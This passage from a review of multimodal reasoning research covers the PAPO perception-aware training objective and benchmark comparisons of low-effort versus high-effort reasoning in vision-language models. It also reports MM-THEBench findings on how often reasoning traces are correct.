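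The other approach needs no list of facts. Wang and colleagues hide 60 percent of the image and measure how much this changes the probability of the model's own solution. If the probability hardly changes, the model may be relying on the question's text instead of the picture. Their method, PAPO, adds a term to the GRPO objective that favors a large difference:

$$\gamma \, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(o \mid q, I) \;\|\; \pi(o \mid q, I_{\text{masked}})\big]$$

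Here π(o | q, I) is the probability of solution o given question q and image I, D_KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and γ sets the weight of the term. Because D_KL has no upper limit, a model can increase it without solving problems better. When γ was too large, one model started writing irrelevant text in the middle of its reasoning. The researchers prevented this by adding a term that discourages very unpredictable output.

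Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 61.7 when trained with PAPO, compared with 58.8 with ordinary GRPO, using the same 39,000 training problems and the same reward. More than half of that gain came from one counting test, where accuracy rose from 73.9 to 89.8 percent. The other eight scores rose by 1.3 points on average. Wang and colleagues also report a relative improvement of 17.5 percent over DAPO, a variant of GRPO, but the DAPO run had collapsed during training, so that figure is a poor guide to the usual benefit. In their manual count, perception errors fell by 30.5 percent with the GRPO version of PAPO.

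*VTPerception-R1* (2025) combines several such rewards, which train the model to cover the key details in the image and the question's text, and to keep its reasoning and answer consistent with both.

### Where longer reasoning helps

Comparing a closed model's results at low and high effort can also show which tasks benefit from long reasoning. Yuan and colleagues ran five closed models (two versions each of GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, plus Claude Sonnet 4.6) on MMGist at both settings. For comparison, the last column gives the lead of all ten closed models over the larger open ones.

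| Type of task | Low effort | High effort | Gain | Closed models' lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and mathematics | 38.9 | 49.1 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| Expert knowledge | 53.9 | 60.1 | 6.2 | 16.5 |
| Visual logic | 27.2 | 31.2 | 4.0 | 7.1 |
| Spatial understanding | 64.6 | 66.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Diagrams and reading text | 64.3 | 66.2 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Visual perception | 59.2 | 60.7 | 1.5 | 8.7 |
| Medicine | 42.5 | 43.7 | 1.2 | 10.0 |

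Longer reasoning is unlikely to close the gap in perception and medicine because the gain in those areas, unlike in science and mathematics, was much smaller than the closed models' lead. Yuan and colleagues infer that perception depends on how well a model encodes the image, not on how deeply it reasons. Their experiment fits that explanation but did not vary the encoder. The experiment also understates the benefit of reasoning training, because a model retains it even at low effort.

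Kimi-VL, a small open model, comes in an ordinary "Instruct" version and a "Thinking" version that reasons at length. On MMGist, the Thinking version scored 25.1 and the Instruct version 25.5. The Thinking version scored 3.6 points higher on science and mathematics but 5.7 lower on expert knowledge and 7.2 lower on diagrams. On the original questions, before Yuan and colleagues filtered them, the Thinking version led by 45.8 to 39.7, so most of its advantage must have come from questions the filters removed.

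This comparison covers only one pair of small models, and both versions were prompted to reason step by step, which probably reduced the difference. The Thinking versions of the newer Qwen3-VL scored about ten points higher than the Instruct versions on *OMIBench*'s Olympiad problems, so the benefit depends on the model and the questions.

Huti and colleagues compared models with and without a dedicated thinking mode on the primary-school puzzles from Zambia and India, but drew no conclusion. The comparison would be weak evidence anyway, because the groups also differ in developer, size and age. Huti and colleagues also note that many of the strongest open reasoning models in January 2026 accepted only text, so open developers had the reasoning methods but had not yet applied all of them to images.

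They also found that, after adjusting for the model and the form of the question, accuracy was 9 points lower on puzzles that involved folding, 5.8 points lower with reflection and 5 points lower with rotation. Average accuracy fell from 38 percent on clean scans to about 30 percent on those with moderate flaws, with the largest drops among the best models. Perception therefore still limited the leading models, including Gemini 3.0, which reasons at length.

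### Open models that already reason at length

By early 2026, the largest open reasoning models could match closed ones on some mixed tests. In *MM-THEBench*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave 14 reasoning models 1,340 questions about images and videos. On the image questions, the open Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking had the highest answer score, 70.6, ahead of GPT-5 (67.9) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (67.3).

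*MM-THEBench* also examines the reasoning traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro listed the steps that each question requires, people corrected the lists, and a language model compared them with each trace. Qwen3-VL's traces covered 58 percent of the necessary steps, but only 23 percent of the steps it wrote were both correct and necessary. GPT-5 appeared more efficient, at 40 percent, but OpenAI hides its real traces, so the researchers had to ask it to write out steps in its answer. Three closed models with visible traces, two from Anthropic and one from ByteDance, scored 22 to 26 percent, about the same as Qwen3-VL.

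Up to 15 percent of right answers came with reasoning traces that contradicted the image, known facts or logic, compared with more than 30 percent of wrong answers. Training that rewards only the final answer would reinforce these faulty traces whenever the answer was right. Perception faults were the most common type, but reasoning faults were more closely associated with wrong answers. Reasoning faults were slightly more common in longer traces, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.23 in five models, though hard questions could cause both long traces and faults.

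A lack of long-reasoning training cannot explain all of the remaining gap. Qwen3-VL Thinking, which led on *MM-THEBench*, still trails Gemini 3 Pro by 20.8 points on VisReason, a test of visual puzzles and everyday scenes. Google may have used more or better reinforcement learning than Alibaba, but outsiders cannot check. However, the open model's largest deficits were in finding, counting and combining details in an image, where ordinary rewards for right answers have helped least.
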